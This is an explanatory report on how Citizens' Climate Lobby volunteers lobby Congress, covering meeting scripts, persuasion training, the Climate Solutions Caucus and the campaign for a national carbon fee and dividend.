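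New members of Congress can be quick to engage. In Michigan in 2017, volunteers and students met several times in a few months with the office of Jack Bergman, then in his first term, according to the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health's *November 2017 Champion* (2017). CCL warns liaisons not to expect to pick up where they left off with returning members, who may have new priorities too.

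The hardest failure to detect is a liaison becoming too fond of an office to press it. CCL has published no count of such cases, and its rules make them harder to detect. It discourages volunteers elsewhere from suggesting actions to a liaison, because it considers this uncomfortable and disempowering, and few people can read the notes. CCL does have some checks. Its national staff choose the main requests for each lobby day, and its scheduling guide has liaisons consider how each new meeting will advance the conversation.

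Neither check determines when to stop asking. Welch's chapter gave up on cosponsorship because it had concluded that the congressman would never agree, but a liaison who just wanted to keep the meetings pleasant could have given the same reason. The chapter then sought his support for the rest of the policy, however, and he gave it publicly.

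## What volunteers say and do in a meeting

Volunteers go into a congressional office with a plan they have rehearsed. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Meeting Plan Template* has teams pick two or three topics, write open-ended questions for each, and leave time for whatever the aide wants to talk about. For its conservative lobby day in April 2026, the group also gave volunteers a toolkit with a sample plan, a sheet on each request, biographies of the members of Congress, a form for notes, and thank-you cards.

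### Who does what

Citizens' Climate Lobby's (CCL's) *Lobby Team Role Descriptions* divides the work of a meeting into eight jobs. The leader runs the meeting and assigns the other jobs. The appreciator thanks the member of Congress for something, the asker makes the request, the time monitor keeps track of time, and the notetaker records what the office says. The other three jobs are delivering letters from constituents, taking a photograph if the office agrees, and handling the follow-up. Most teams have four to six people, so some volunteers do two jobs. CCL prefers that constituents do the thanking and asking.

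The time monitor also tracks how much each side talks, aiming for half each, and counts the team's open-ended questions. Zakrzewski, in *How to meet with your member of Congress*, recommends letting the office do most of the talking. Both targets are hard to meet for volunteers who have travelled across the country planning to give a speech.

### Half an hour in an office

Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Meeting Outline (After Initial Meeting)* has 15 steps, but the only timing it specifies is a warning five minutes before the end. The other timings below are illustrative and assume a half-hour meeting.

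| Minutes | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Thanks the aide for meeting them and asks how much time there is |
| 2–6 | Gives names, home towns and reasons for caring about climate |
| 6–8 | Thanks the member for something specific and hands over any letters |
| 8–10 | States the request, sums up the last meeting and checks the member's position |
| 10–25 | Asks questions, responds to earlier concerns and offers information |
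| 25–28 | Repeats the request and asks for an answer, with a smaller request ready |
| 28–30 | Agrees on the follow-up and thanks the aide again |

The thanks need not be about climate. Squire suggests in *Practice effective climate lobbying with a meeting demonstration* that a veteran might mention a bill that helped local veterans, or a parent might mention the member's visit to a child's school.

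The team makes its main request twice, so an aide who has to leave early will still have heard it. The second time, the asker asks whether the member is willing to do it now. If the answer is no, the team finds out why and makes a smaller request, which CCL calls a supporting ask.

The smaller request follows a rule that CCL shares with the anti-poverty group RESULTS, whose *Champion Scale* advises volunteers to ask for something just above the member's current level of support. CCL's *How To Work With Existing Cosponsors* gives a six-level version of the scale: opposed, neutral or uninformed, supporter, advocate, leader and spokesperson, and champion. Volunteers might ask a neutral member to cosponsor a bill, and an existing cosponsor to talk to colleagues about it.

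The supporting ask can be for a different bill from the main one. In April 2026 the main ask was permitting reform, and the supporting ask, for senators only, was the Fix Our Forests Act. A senator who agreed to support that act had done something CCL wanted, but was no closer to supporting permitting reform.

The team leaves a one-page summary of each request, then compares impressions and checks the notes in the hallway. Everyone signs a thank-you card for the office. One volunteer writes to the aide within a day or two and includes any material the team promised.

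### An invented exchange

In this invented conversation, set on the July 2026 lobby day, four volunteers meet an energy aide to a Republican senator from a rural state.

A veteran thanks the senator for a bill that kept her local clinic open. The aide is pleased, but warns that "the senator isn't interested in climate bills". The asker, a retired lineman, says that's useful to know and asks what the senator hears from home about electricity. The aide says it's mostly about prices, and that the local co-op has been waiting six years for a federal permit for one power line. The lineman replies, "So people need the line, and the wait is driving them mad."

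The aide agrees, but says the senator won't accept Washington telling landowners where the towers go, and asks whether this bill lets federal regulators overrule the state. "I don't know, and I don't want to guess," says the lineman. "I'll find out and email you by Thursday." He asks what else the senator would want from a permitting bill. The aide says the senator would want a deadline, because six years is ridiculous.

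With five minutes left, the lineman asks whether the senator would tell his party's leaders that he wants a permitting bill finished this year. The aide can't promise that. The lineman then asks whether the senator would cosponsor the Fix Our Forests Act. The aide agrees to raise it with him, and suggests that the volunteers talk to the manager of the co-op, whose opinion the senator trusts.

### Getting the other person to make the case

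The lineman never argues about climate change. He admits what he doesn't know, which gives him a reason to write again. The aide, not the lineman, calls the present system ridiculous. CCL doesn't expect its volunteers to be experts. *Here's how one group pitches a carbon tax to the GOP* (Hulac, 2018) quotes a volunteer who ran a children's theatre company: "They're here to be the face, the human face." CCL also tells volunteers to ask permission before offering information and to avoid other political subjects.

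Much of this comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling technique for people who both want and don't want to change. Dave Christian, a clinical psychologist and CCL volunteer in Utah, used it with veterans who had problems with drugs or alcohol. Christian argues in a CCL post that trying to correct or persuade such people makes them resist. The counsellor therefore asks questions that lead them to give their own reasons for changing.

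Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Motivational Interviewing* teaches four skills under the acronym OARS:

- Open-ended questions, such as "How much do you know about our bill?" in place of "Will you support it?" (An aide could still answer "not much".)
- Affirmations, which recognise a person's efforts or values without grading them.
- Reflective listening, or putting what the person has said into other words, as the lineman does with the wait for the permit.
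- Summaries of the problem as the other person sees it, and of anything the two sides have agreed.

Volunteers listen for "change talk", meaning anything the other person says in favour of changing. It might express a desire, an ability, a reason or a need to change, and later a commitment, a readiness to start or a step already taken. Volunteers practise in groups of three. For four minutes, one plays the advocate and another plays someone unsure about the bill, while the third counts how often the advocate uses each technique.

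Christian tried this approach with Rob Bishop, then his congressman. Three science professors gave Bishop their statistics on the carbon fee, and he stared at them with his arms crossed. The team then asked about his own interest in climate solutions. He told them about a recent meeting with President Obama, and by the end he was smiling and had accepted an economic study of the policy. Christian does not report that Bishop committed to supporting the carbon fee.

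CCL cites more than 1,000 studies of motivational interviewing, but Congress is an unusual place to use the method. An aide can't decide how a senator votes the way a patient can decide to stop drinking, and a senator who privately likes a bill may still fear losing the next primary.

### BRIDGE

BRIDGE (Building Relationships in Dialogue, Growth, and Engagement), the training programme that CCL launched in January 2026, teaches these skills at greater length. It has nine trainings in three units, spread over the first three quarters of the year (Tennant, 2026, *Celebrating the launch of BRIDGE*).

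The first unit covers how people come to their beliefs. It uses moral foundations theory, which attributes political disagreement partly to the different weight people give to values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Volunteers then practise moral reframing, which means presenting a policy in terms of the listener's values. In March they rehearsed this on an imaginary county commissioner, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Applying Moral Reframing to Climate Policy* (2026).

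In the second unit, volunteers research their own member of Congress and choose a realistic next request. In *CCL's Theory of Change*, Citizens' Climate Lobby names three conditions for a member to act. Climate policy must be "salient", meaning that constituents visibly want it, "feasible", which CCL uses unusually to mean that the member personally thinks the policy is a good idea, and politically "safe". CCL considers safety the rarest of the three, and in its autumn 2025 survey only 42% of volunteers thought their member felt safe acting on climate.

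The third unit, which CCL scheduled for July, covers motivational interviewing, calming hostile conversations and persuasion. Each online training takes about 20 minutes to read, and most end with a five-question quiz. More than 200 people, or about 1% of CCL's active volunteers, attended the first live session.

### What the evidence shows

Sherman, Shteyn and colleagues (2020), in *The exchange between citizens and elected officials*, surveyed an organisation's volunteers before and after a lobby day in November 2018. The organisation helped write the survey. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but the lobby day and policy match those of Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL), and two of the researchers later presented the results on a podcast for CCL volunteers.

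Of 352 participants, 292 answered questions after the lobby day. Each answered about one meeting, usually with their own representative's office, and 88% had met staff rather than the member. They rated the office's support for a carbon fee from 1 to 7 at the start and end of the meeting. Among the 230 who gave both ratings, 57.4% thought support hadn't changed, 30.4% (about 70 people) thought it rose and 12.1% (about 28) thought it fell.

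Both ratings are volunteers' impressions, given after the meeting, and nobody asked the offices. Most volunteers saw no movement, even though an aide may sound more encouraging at the end of a meeting out of courtesy, and volunteers who have just spent a day on Capitol Hill have reason to hope it worked.

Nearly all the volunteers surveyed (96.9%) said they had talked about shared values. The researchers connect this with "affirmation", the idea that people are more open to unwelcome information when they feel secure about themselves. They retell a New York Times story about an activist who began by thanking a Republican congressman for his service in Iraq. The congressman felt less guarded and eventually backed the activist's climate proposal. But most research on affirmation comes from laboratory and online studies, where people usually write about their own values rather than being thanked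 by a lobbyist. The volunteers also used the approach more with Democrats than with Republicans, although in theory it should help most with opponents.

Of the four approaches tested, only talking about the long-term costs of climate change was associated with a perceived rise in support. Volunteers who did this "a great deal" reported final support about half a point higher than those who didn't do it at all, after adjusting for the starting level. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the p-value was 0.019 and a standard correction for testing four approaches would require a value below 0.0125.

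One result casts some doubt on BRIDGE. Before the lobby day, Sherman and colleagues randomly chose about half of one group of volunteers to read descriptions of the four approaches in a survey. There was no consistent sign that these volunteers used the approaches more than the rest of the group. Reading a survey is much less preparation than BRIDGE's nine trainings, but the result suggests that knowing a technique doesn't guarantee that volunteers will use it in a meeting.

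No published study appears to have measured what congressional offices did as a result of CCL meetings. Such a study would be difficult for November 2018 because the volunteers visited every office, leaving none for comparison. Sherman and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of congressional staff underestimated their constituents' support for limiting carbon dioxide, so volunteers may at least have information that staff lack.

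Jennifer Tyler gives the best account from the side being lobbied. Besides describing the meeting that was mostly about local sports, she told Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) volunteers that she was annoyed when her boss kept stopping to talk to them in hallways and elevators while she was trying to get him to hearings on time. She works for CCL, so she has an obvious interest in telling stories like this.

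### What courtesy costs a legislator

A member of Congress can enjoy all this and give nothing in return. For half an hour of an aide's time, the office gets warm thanks, a signed card and perhaps a friendly photograph on social media. The member can still vote against everything the volunteers asked for, knowing they will be just as polite next year. Bishop's smiles are as consistent with this account as with Christian's.

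Some CCL volunteers made the same complaint after Congress cut the clean energy tax credits in July 2025, arguing that members of Congress faced no consequences for disappointing them. The Nation (2025) reported Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's view that Republicans went silent on climate in return for oil industry money, especially after the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in 2010. If he is right, volunteers' politeness in meetings does little to change that arrangement.

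The usual defence of CCL's politeness is that volunteers need access before any pressure can work. CCL's liaison to Senator Ted Cruz's office argues in *Speaking to Politicians About Climate Change or Any Other Issue* that politicians get so many angry messages that they delete or ignore them, so polite visitors get a hearing. The same page has a photograph of Cruz with about 40 people at a CCL event in 2017. The photograph shows that CCL had access to Cruz, but critics of its politeness don't deny that being polite helps volunteers get access.

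Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) opposes any pressure on members of Congress to agree, because people who feel forced tend to resist. It tells volunteers to avoid using fear or shame, debating, or trying to "win". Volunteers may say they are disappointed with a vote, and even that constituents will remember it at election time, but CCL discourages them from threatening to vote anyone out.

CCL offers members of Congress political cover instead of threats, through local endorsements and praise for cosponsors in the press. Members who act therefore get something that those who only take meetings don't. This is a reasonable approach to members who want to act but are afraid to. It gives members who are content to do nothing little reason to change, since they still face no penalty for refusing.

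### When a meeting has failed

Squire reports that Brett Cease, who now runs CCL's field operations, has described the "worst outcome" as leaving an office with "no idea why they are there". A meeting also fails if the volunteers don't learn the member's position or what stands in the way, or if they never send what they promised. It also fails if they make the office less willing to help, as about one in eight volunteers thought they had in 2018.

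A meeting can be useful even if the member refuses the request, because the team may learn the member's real objection or whose opinion the member trusts. But if an office has taken four meetings over two years, and the notes show the same position, the same objection and no action on even the smaller requests, the lobbying has failed there, even if the last meeting was friendly.

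## Working with both parties and the Climate Solutions Caucus

CCL describes itself as nonpartisan, meaning that it doesn't endorse candidates or campaign for a party, and bipartisan, meaning that it works with Republicans and Democrats. Its election-year guide, *Campaign Season Activities*, gives a practical reason for both: CCL's plans will become law only if a significant number of elected officials from each party support them. The best test of this approach is the Climate Solutions Caucus, a group of House members from both parties that one CCL volunteer spent nearly three years trying to create.

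### What the rules forbid

The guide tells volunteers to keep lobbying their members of Congress whatever their stance on climate policy, even those about to retire. Chapters may not endorse candidates, attack them or hand out their campaign material. A sitting member can speak to a chapter as its representative, but a chapter that invites one candidate has to invite them all. Volunteers may attend a fundraiser as private citizens, as long as the chapter doesn't pay. Volunteers who run for partisan office may talk about CCL but can't claim its endorsement. CCL also asks its better-known local leaders to consider how their social media posts will look, because they will have to lobby whoever wins.

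CCL tries to be even-handed, but it adapts its message to the audience. For 2026, it suggests that volunteers talk to Republican candidates, and even some moderate Democrats, about clean energy and slow permitting rather than asking them directly about climate change. It suggests asking Democrats how they will work with Republicans. Ideally, left-leaning volunteers go to Democratic events and right-leaning ones go to Republican events.

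### Conservative volunteers

CCL's right-of-centre volunteers met 47 Republican offices at their separate lobby day in March 2024, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Right-of-center climate advocates meet with 47 Republican offices* (2024), and 47 again a year later, about a sixth of the Republicans in Congress each time. Attendance fell from about 70 conservatives in 2024 to 50 in 2025, and the 2026 event was smaller and held online. Most Republican offices are therefore more likely to meet CCL through the ordinary summer teams.

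CCL also picks requests that Republicans might grant. In 2025 its conservative volunteers asked congressional offices to keep the clean energy tax credits, support the Fix Our Forests Act and explore tariffs on polluting imports. Jennifer Tyler said the economy was the "key angle" for getting into many Republican offices, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby. When permitting reform became the main request in 2026, Tyler said Republicans with permitting bills needed to work out the terms of a deal with Democrats, according to Winchester's *CCL's 2026 Conservative Conference and Lobby Day puts permitting front and center* (2026).

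### Jay Butera and the Florida Republicans

In June 2013 Jay Butera, a retired businessman from the Philadelphia suburbs, got talking about climate change with Ted Deutch, a Democrat from south Florida, in a House cafeteria. Butera came to think that Florida was the place to find Republicans willing to act, because seawater was already flooding streets in Miami.

Initially, no Republican would be the first to join a climate group, though several said they might join once a colleague had. Even Democrats advised Butera to keep the word "climate" out of the group's name. He spent six months trying to arrange a meeting between Florida's Republicans in Congress and local leaders, but the plan proved unworkable, according to Valk's *The Climate Solutions Caucus*, an account by CCL's spokesman.

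The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby, made an easier request. It led a coalition that asked Republicans to sponsor a resolution acknowledging that climate change was a problem and that the House should work on solutions, without committing anyone to a policy. In September 2014 Chris Gibson, a New York Republican who had already met several times with his local CCL chapter, agreed to introduce the resolution. The coalition wanted ten Republican cosponsors before he introduced it.

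Butera had a list of Florida Republicans to ask, but until that year CCL had no chapter south of Tampa. He had spent ten days in Miami in April, offering to hand-deliver people's messages to Congress in exchange for their contact details, and had collected 70 names. That December he helped train the new chapter. The chapter then gathered signatures from mayors, business leaders and scientists on a letter asking south Florida's representatives to support the resolution.

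Carlos Curbelo, a Republican new to the House, agreed in March 2015 to be the first cosponsor. A county commissioner from his district had given him the letter when it had 35 signatures, and it eventually had 55. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, Florida's most senior House member, signed on after meeting CCL volunteers in Washington and 14 local leaders in Miami, who had received three days' notice from her office.

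Gibson introduced the resolution in September 2015. As a secondary request, Butera had been asking the same offices about a caucus, and he could now tell Curbelo that three other Republicans would join. Curbelo and Deutch formed the caucus in February 2016.

CCL's part in founding the caucus is unusually well documented. When Reilly asked how the caucus began for *'Noah's Ark approach' and coastal flooding win GOP converts* (2016), several people referred her to Butera. She also credits the Quaker coalition, a conservative climate group called RepublicEn, and Florida's mayors and businesses. However, the story is weak evidence of what an ordinary chapter can do, because Butera had the time to commute to Washington by train and personally commissioned a poll of Ros-Lehtinen's district. Other volunteers could more easily copy the order of his requests, which began with a resolution that carried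 very little political risk for Republicans.

### Joining in pairs

Members had to join the caucus in pairs, one from each party, under what Deutch called the "Noah's Ark approach". This stopped the caucus from filling up with Democrats. It reached 20 members in 2016, lost several to defeat or retirement that November, and then grew quickly. By late 2018 its 90 members, 45 from each party, made up more than a fifth of the House.

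The rule also gave the caucus a reason to accept any Republican who applied, since each Democrat needed a Republican partner to join. ThinkProgress' *House climate caucus loses its Republican co-founder* reported that Democrats were waiting to get in. Matt Gaetz of Florida introduced a bill to abolish the Environmental Protection Agency in February 2017 and joined the caucus that November. Curbelo defended him as a champion of the Everglades who opposed drilling off Florida's coast.

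In February 2018, nearly 70% of the caucus's 35 Republicans held competitive seats, compared with less than a sixth of the whole House, according to InsideClimate News' *These Republicans Claim Climate Caucus Credentials, but Their Votes Tell Another Story*. Many had an electoral reason to look concerned about the climate. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, a political science paper, offers a more generous explanation for the caucus's growth: some Republicans may have been trying to build a reputation as leaders on the issue before their party changed its position.

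### The carbon tax vote of July 2018

On 19 July 2018 the House voted on a nonbinding resolution declaring that a carbon tax would harm the American economy. Steve Scalise, the third-ranking House Republican, sponsored it, and conservative groups had asked for the vote to put members on record before the November elections. CCL opposed the resolution, and a briefing by the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, listed it as an opponent.

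The resolution passed 229 to 180. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*, 222 Republicans and seven Democrats voted for it, while 174 Democrats and six Republicans voted against it.

According to InsideClimate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*, only four of the caucus's 43 Republicans voted no: Curbelo, Ros-Lehtinen, Brian Fitzpatrick and Mia Love. A fifth, Ryan Costello, voted "present", so at most 38 voted for the resolution. Roll Call's *Most GOP Climate Caucus Members Back Anti-Carbon Tax Measure* (2018) counted the other two Republicans who voted no, Trey Hollingsworth and Francis Rooney, as caucus members too. Even on that count, only about one in seven of the caucus's Republicans voted no. The resolution would have failed if 25 of its supporters had switched sides.

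Some of them had a defence. Fred Upton, who had joined the caucus that January, said he had never been a fan of a carbon tax. The resolution also left out the option of returning carbon tax revenue to households. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who campaigns for a carbon tax, said he might have voted for it himself because it was useless.

CCL called the result progress because no Republican had voted against the same resolution in 2016. Valk told InsideClimate News that opposing Scalise could cost members their committee assignments. In *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes*, Winchester noted that the resolution's cosponsors had fallen from 155 in 2013 to 48, and argued that the caucus had "detoxified" climate change in Congress.

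The comparison with 2016 is weaker than it looks. Fitzpatrick, Hollingsworth and Rooney only entered the House in 2017, so at most three Republicans had changed their position. Two of them, Curbelo and Ros-Lehtinen, were already in the caucus when the 2016 vote was held but didn't vote no. The caucus may have emboldened them since, but Ros-Lehtinen was about to retire and Curbelo was days away from introducing his own carbon tax.

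### The 2018 election

That November, 15 of the 35 caucus Republicans seeking re-election lost, according to Carbon Tax Center's *Goodbye to the Climate Solutions Caucus* (2018), which leaves out the two members from US territories. Curbelo was among those defeated. The caucus Republicans' loss rate was 43%, compared with roughly 10–15% for all House Republican incumbents. Seven more caucus Republicans had stood down, and one had lost his primary.

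Joining the caucus probably didn't cause these losses. Most of its Republicans held the kind of seat that Democrats were winning that year, and Pew Research Center (2018) found that the House Republicans who lost were generally more moderate. But CCL was trying to convince Republicans that acting on climate was politically safe, and the Republican who had done most for the caucus had just lost his seat.

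His case also showed a limit of CCL's neutrality. Roll Call's *Midterms Wash Away Nearly Half of Climate Caucus Republicans* (2018) reported that the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, endorsed Curbelo's opponent. The Environmental Defense Fund's political arm supported him. CCL's rules prevented it from endorsing him, so it couldn't reward an ally when he most needed help.

### After Curbelo

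The caucus let returning Democrats rejoin without partners, and in June 2019 it relaunched with 22 Republicans and 41 Democrats, according to the science magazine Eos. It then did little for four years. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, relaunched it again in July 2023. They announced that it once more had equal numbers from each party, but Dumain (2023) found in *Remember the Climate Solutions Caucus?* that it was one Republican short, because a congresswoman on its list said she wasn't a member. Earlier that year, Garbarino had voted to eliminate clean energy tax incentives.

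By August 2025 the caucus had 56 members, evenly divided between the parties, and a new Democratic co-chair, Scott Peters of California. *Scott Peters named co-chair of bipartisan climate caucus* (Brugger, 2025) described the caucus's legislative success since 2023 as "limited, if any".

Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, founded a Senate counterpart in October 2019. Like the House caucus, it admits members in pairs. Its early members included prominent Republicans such as Mitt Romney, Marco Rubio and Lindsey Graham. But the caucus can act only if all its members agree, so a single senator can keep it from backing a bill.

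### Political cover

Critics argued that the House caucus let Republicans look concerned about the climate without voting for climate action. RL Miller, who runs the advocacy group Climate Hawks Vote, called some of them "climate peacocks". Norman Ornstein, a scholar of Congress, told InsideClimate News that joining was a safe way to please voters worried about climate change without angering party leaders. Mark Reynolds, then CCL's executive director, conceded that the criticism would remain fair until the caucus produced meaningful bipartisan bills.

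The voting record mostly supports the critics. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on how often they vote its way on environmental issues. In 2017 the caucus's Republicans averaged 16%, compared with 5% for all House Republicans and 97% for the caucus's Democrats. The gap between the two Republican averages amounts to about four of that year's 35 votes. All the caucus's Republicans voted to make cross-border pipelines easier to approve, and most voted for a tax bill that opened the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling.

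The caucus may not have caused even the difference of about four votes. *Turning Back the Republican Reversal*, an undergraduate thesis (Barcus 2020), cites several studies that found members from competitive districts vote more moderately, and most of these Republicans came from such districts. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of members' votes before and after they joined. Such a study would have to separate the effect of joining from changes in the bills that came up for a vote, especially after Donald Trump became president in 2017.

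The best evidence that the caucus changed votes comes from July 2017, when a Republican tried to cancel a Pentagon study of how climate change affects national security. Of the 24 Republicans then in the caucus, 22 helped to defeat the amendment, compared with about one in nine of the other House Republicans. Curbelo called the vote the caucus's first effort to organise around a legislative goal. But these Republicans were already more moderate than their party, and the vote only preserved a study. Most of them voted with their leaders on the carbon tax resolution a year later.

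If Republicans joined the caucus for electoral cover, it didn't save many of their seats, although some might have lost by more without it. In 2019, Reynolds told Eos that opponents would be quick to point out if a caucus member wasn't working on solutions. That may deter inaction by members in swing districts, but those in safe seats have little reason to worry about it.

### A permitted subject

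CCL's main defence of the caucus is that it made climate change something Republicans could discuss. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The House Climate Solutions Caucus*, membership makes it "safe and politically smart" for both parties to talk about climate solutions and then implement them. Republicans did become more willing to talk about it. In 2014 Butera had to avoid the word "climate", and four years later 45 Republicans belonged to a caucus with the word in its name. Reynolds also predicted that patience would "eventually be rewarded with major legislation", according to BloombergQuint's *These Republican Climate Hawks Get Low Environmental Marks* (2018), but the House caucus has produced no such law of its own.

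The Conservative Climate Caucus, which John Curtis started in 2021, now has 66 House members, all Republicans. That suggests climate change has become easier for Republicans to raise, though it is hard to say how much the older Climate Solutions Caucus contributed. E&E News' *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus* reports that the League of Conservation Voters made the same complaint about the new caucus's voting records. Caucus members replied that they had helped to defeat amendments that would have gutted energy efficiency programmes.

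Much of that openness has since disappeared. E&E News' *Where are the climate Republicans?* described the few Republicans who still promote renewable energy as increasingly isolated in Trump's party. CCL effectively admitted the same thing in 2026 when it advised talking to Republican candidates about permits rather than climate. If CCL's own volunteers have to raise climate indirectly, the caucus did not make it a safe subject for Republicans for long.

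Democrats passed the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without any Republican votes. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, report that members of Congress now very rarely break with their party on climate. They credit the act partly to growing unity among Democrats, and suggest that advocacy groups may have helped by mobilising concerned voters instead of trying to persuade unconvinced politicians. This seriously challenges CCL's approach, because one party acting alone achieved far more in 2022 than the caucus had in six years. But Republicans largely repealed the act's clean energy tax credits in 2025 without Democratic votes, which is evidence for CCL's view that a climate law needs support from both parties to last.

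Permitting has given the parties more to talk about, and Republicans can support faster permits without mentioning climate change. Garbarino and Houlahan chose permitting as the relaunched caucus's first subject in 2023, and Peters said in 2025 that it was ripe for compromise. *House conservative climate group leans into permitting* (Davidson and Cama, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Conservative Climate Caucus, which had been mostly silent in that Congress, had also made it a major target.

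## The campaign for a national carbon price

For most of its history, CCL's main legislative goal was a national carbon fee and dividend. Its volunteers began asking for one in January 2009 and waited almost ten years for a bill that closely matched their proposal. Ted Deutch, the Florida Democrat who co-chaired the Climate Solutions Caucus, introduced the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act on 27 November 2018. E&E News' *Lawmakers roll out landmark bipartisan carbon bill* described it as the first bipartisan carbon tax bill in nearly a decade and reported that it was unlikely to pass in that Congress, which had little more than a month left.

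### What the bill would have done

The fee would have started at $15 a ton and risen by $10 a year, as in CCL's early proposal. Refineries, coal mines, importers and companies putting natural gas into pipelines would have paid it. Under the 2021 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021* (2021), the fee would have risen by $15 instead after any year in which the country missed its emissions target. The targets fell by 5% of 2010 emissions a year from 2023 to 2030 and by 3% a year after that, reaching zero in 2050. Before adjustment for inflation, the fee would have been $105 in 2030 if the country had met every target and $140 if it had missed them all.

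Each adult would have received a full share of the revenue every month and each child under 19 a half share, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Introduction To The Energy Innovation Act*. A couple with two children would therefore have received three times as much as a person living alone. The government would have kept only enough to run the scheme. Importers of goods such as steel, aluminium and cement would have paid a charge to match the domestic fee, and exporters to countries without a similar policy would have received a refund.

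The fee would have stopped rising once emissions from fossil fuels fell to a tenth of their 2010 level. The government would have ended the scheme once an adult's dividend had also been under $20 a month for three consecutive years.

The bill differed from CCL's proposal in a few ways. For example, it refunded the fee on fuel used by farmers and the armed forces, and it paid companies for capturing carbon. CCL's legislative staff concluded that none of the differences would much affect emissions or household finances. The 2018 and 2019 versions also restricted regulation. According to CCL, the 2019 bill would have placed a ten-year pause on the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to regulate the emissions covered by the fee. This was a concession to companies and conservatives who wanted a carbon tax in place of regulations.

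### Five introductions and no vote

Members of Congress introduced the bill four times in the House and once in the Senate. The cosponsor counts below exclude the sponsor, who was a Democrat each time.

| Introduced | Bill | Democratic cosponsors | Republican cosponsors | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2018 | H.R. 7173 | 6 | 3 | Died in committee |
| 19 December 2018 | S. 3791 | 0 | 1 | Expired about two weeks later, with that Congress |
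| 24 January 2019 | H.R. 763 | 85 | 1 | Sent to committees, no vote |
| 1 April 2021 | H.R. 2307 | 95 | 0 | Sent to committees, no vote |
| 27 September 2023 | H.R. 5744 | 32 | 0 | Sent to committees, no vote |

The House counts come from LegiScan's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2018* (2018), ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019* (2019), ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021* (2021) and AIP's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act* (2023). The Senate count comes from CCL's guide. The last action on the 2023 bill was its referral to two subcommittees in December 2024, days before that Congress ended, according to CongressDocket's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2023* (2023).

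The bill had its most bipartisan support in late 2018, when it had the least chance of passing. Of the four Republicans who signed it that year, Representative Dave Trott and Senator Jeff Flake left Congress within weeks. Francis Rooney of Florida was the only Republican to sign the 2019 version, and he left two years later. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania is still in the House but has signed on to a different carbon tax.

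CCL had much more success with Democrats. The 2021 bill's sponsor and 95 cosponsors made up more than two-fifths of the Democrats in the House. CCL often credited its volunteers with winning cosponsors. In April 2021, for example, 2,202 volunteers sent 6,880 messages to Congress, and seven more members signed on in under two weeks. CCL's *Seven More Cosponsors For Energy Innovation And Carbon Dividend Act* (2021) says the seven joined "primarily because of the lobbying efforts of CCL volunteers".

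However, CCL's own lists show that all seven had cosponsored the 2019 version. At least 68 of the 95 cosponsors in 2021 had done so. The volunteers may well have got these members to sign again sooner than they otherwise would have, but most of the 2021 cosponsors were Democrats renewing their support. Some had been easy to persuade in the first place. When Denny Heck of Washington signed in 2019, his CCL liaison said the chapter had known "from the outset" that he was receptive, according to CCL's *More Cosponsors For Energy Innovation Act*.

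### Forty-nine votes out of fifty

A carbon price came closest to passing in 2021, through a different bill. Democrats controlled the House and had 50 senators, with the vice president to break ties. They were drafting a $3.5 trillion package of social and climate spending, later called Build Back Better, and needed all 50 senators' votes to pass it through budget reconciliation.

The carbon price entered the talks largely as a way to pay for the package. Sobczyk, Koss and Dumain (2021) reported in *Carbon pricing back in the mix for reconciliation* that a Senate Finance Committee document that circulated in August listed a tax starting at $15 a ton, with rebates for people on low incomes. According to CSIS's *Could a Carbon Tax Save the Build Back Better Agenda?*, Senator Kyrsten Sinema's reluctance to raise corporate taxes had reportedly helped bring the idea up. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the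 committee's chairman, took charge of the plan and worked on it with Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island.

Tom Carper of Delaware and Ben Cardin of Maryland, who also sat on the committee, spoke up for a carbon price that September. House Democrats were much less enthusiastic. Their committees had already voted on a package of tax incentives, a methane fee and payments to electricity companies that switched to cleaner power. Don Beyer of Virginia said he was "very much for carbon pricing, but not in this bill", and that he would have felt differently two months earlier (Sobczyk, Koss and Dumain, 2021, *Carbon tax fight brews among Democrats*). Beyer is on CCL's list of cosponsors for that Congress, so his case shows how little cosponsorship may commit a member to when the decision comes.

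Another House Democrat, Sean Casten of Illinois, criticized the dividend itself, arguing that giving all the money back guaranteed that none of it would pay for cutting emissions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats shoot down carbon tax backup plan*.

In October, Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support the payments to electricity companies, and supporters of a carbon price offered it as a replacement. Manchin replied that it was "not on the board at all". He had said in September that "any type of a tax is going to be passed on to the people". Jon Tester of Montana told reporters he was "not a big fan" either (The Hill, *Manchin, Tester voice opposition to carbon tax*). The White House did not rule out a carbon tax. Its spokeswoman said President Biden thought one could be designed without breaking his promise not to raise taxes on people earning under $400,000 a year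 (Gardner, Hunnicutt and Mason, 2021, *White House does not rule out carbon tax despite Manchin comment*).

On 6 November, at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, Whitehouse announced that the plan had "49 out of 50 votes" among Senate Democrats, and that the House and the White House had promised to go along. The missing vote was Manchin's. Dlouhy (2021), in *Joe Manchin stands between the White House and its carbon-tax plan*, reports that the fee would have started below $20 a ton and exempted unleaded gasoline. Consumers and displaced fossil fuel workers might each have received some of the revenue. The plan was much weaker than the bill CCL's volunteers had been promoting, which covered gasoline and paid everyone a dividend.

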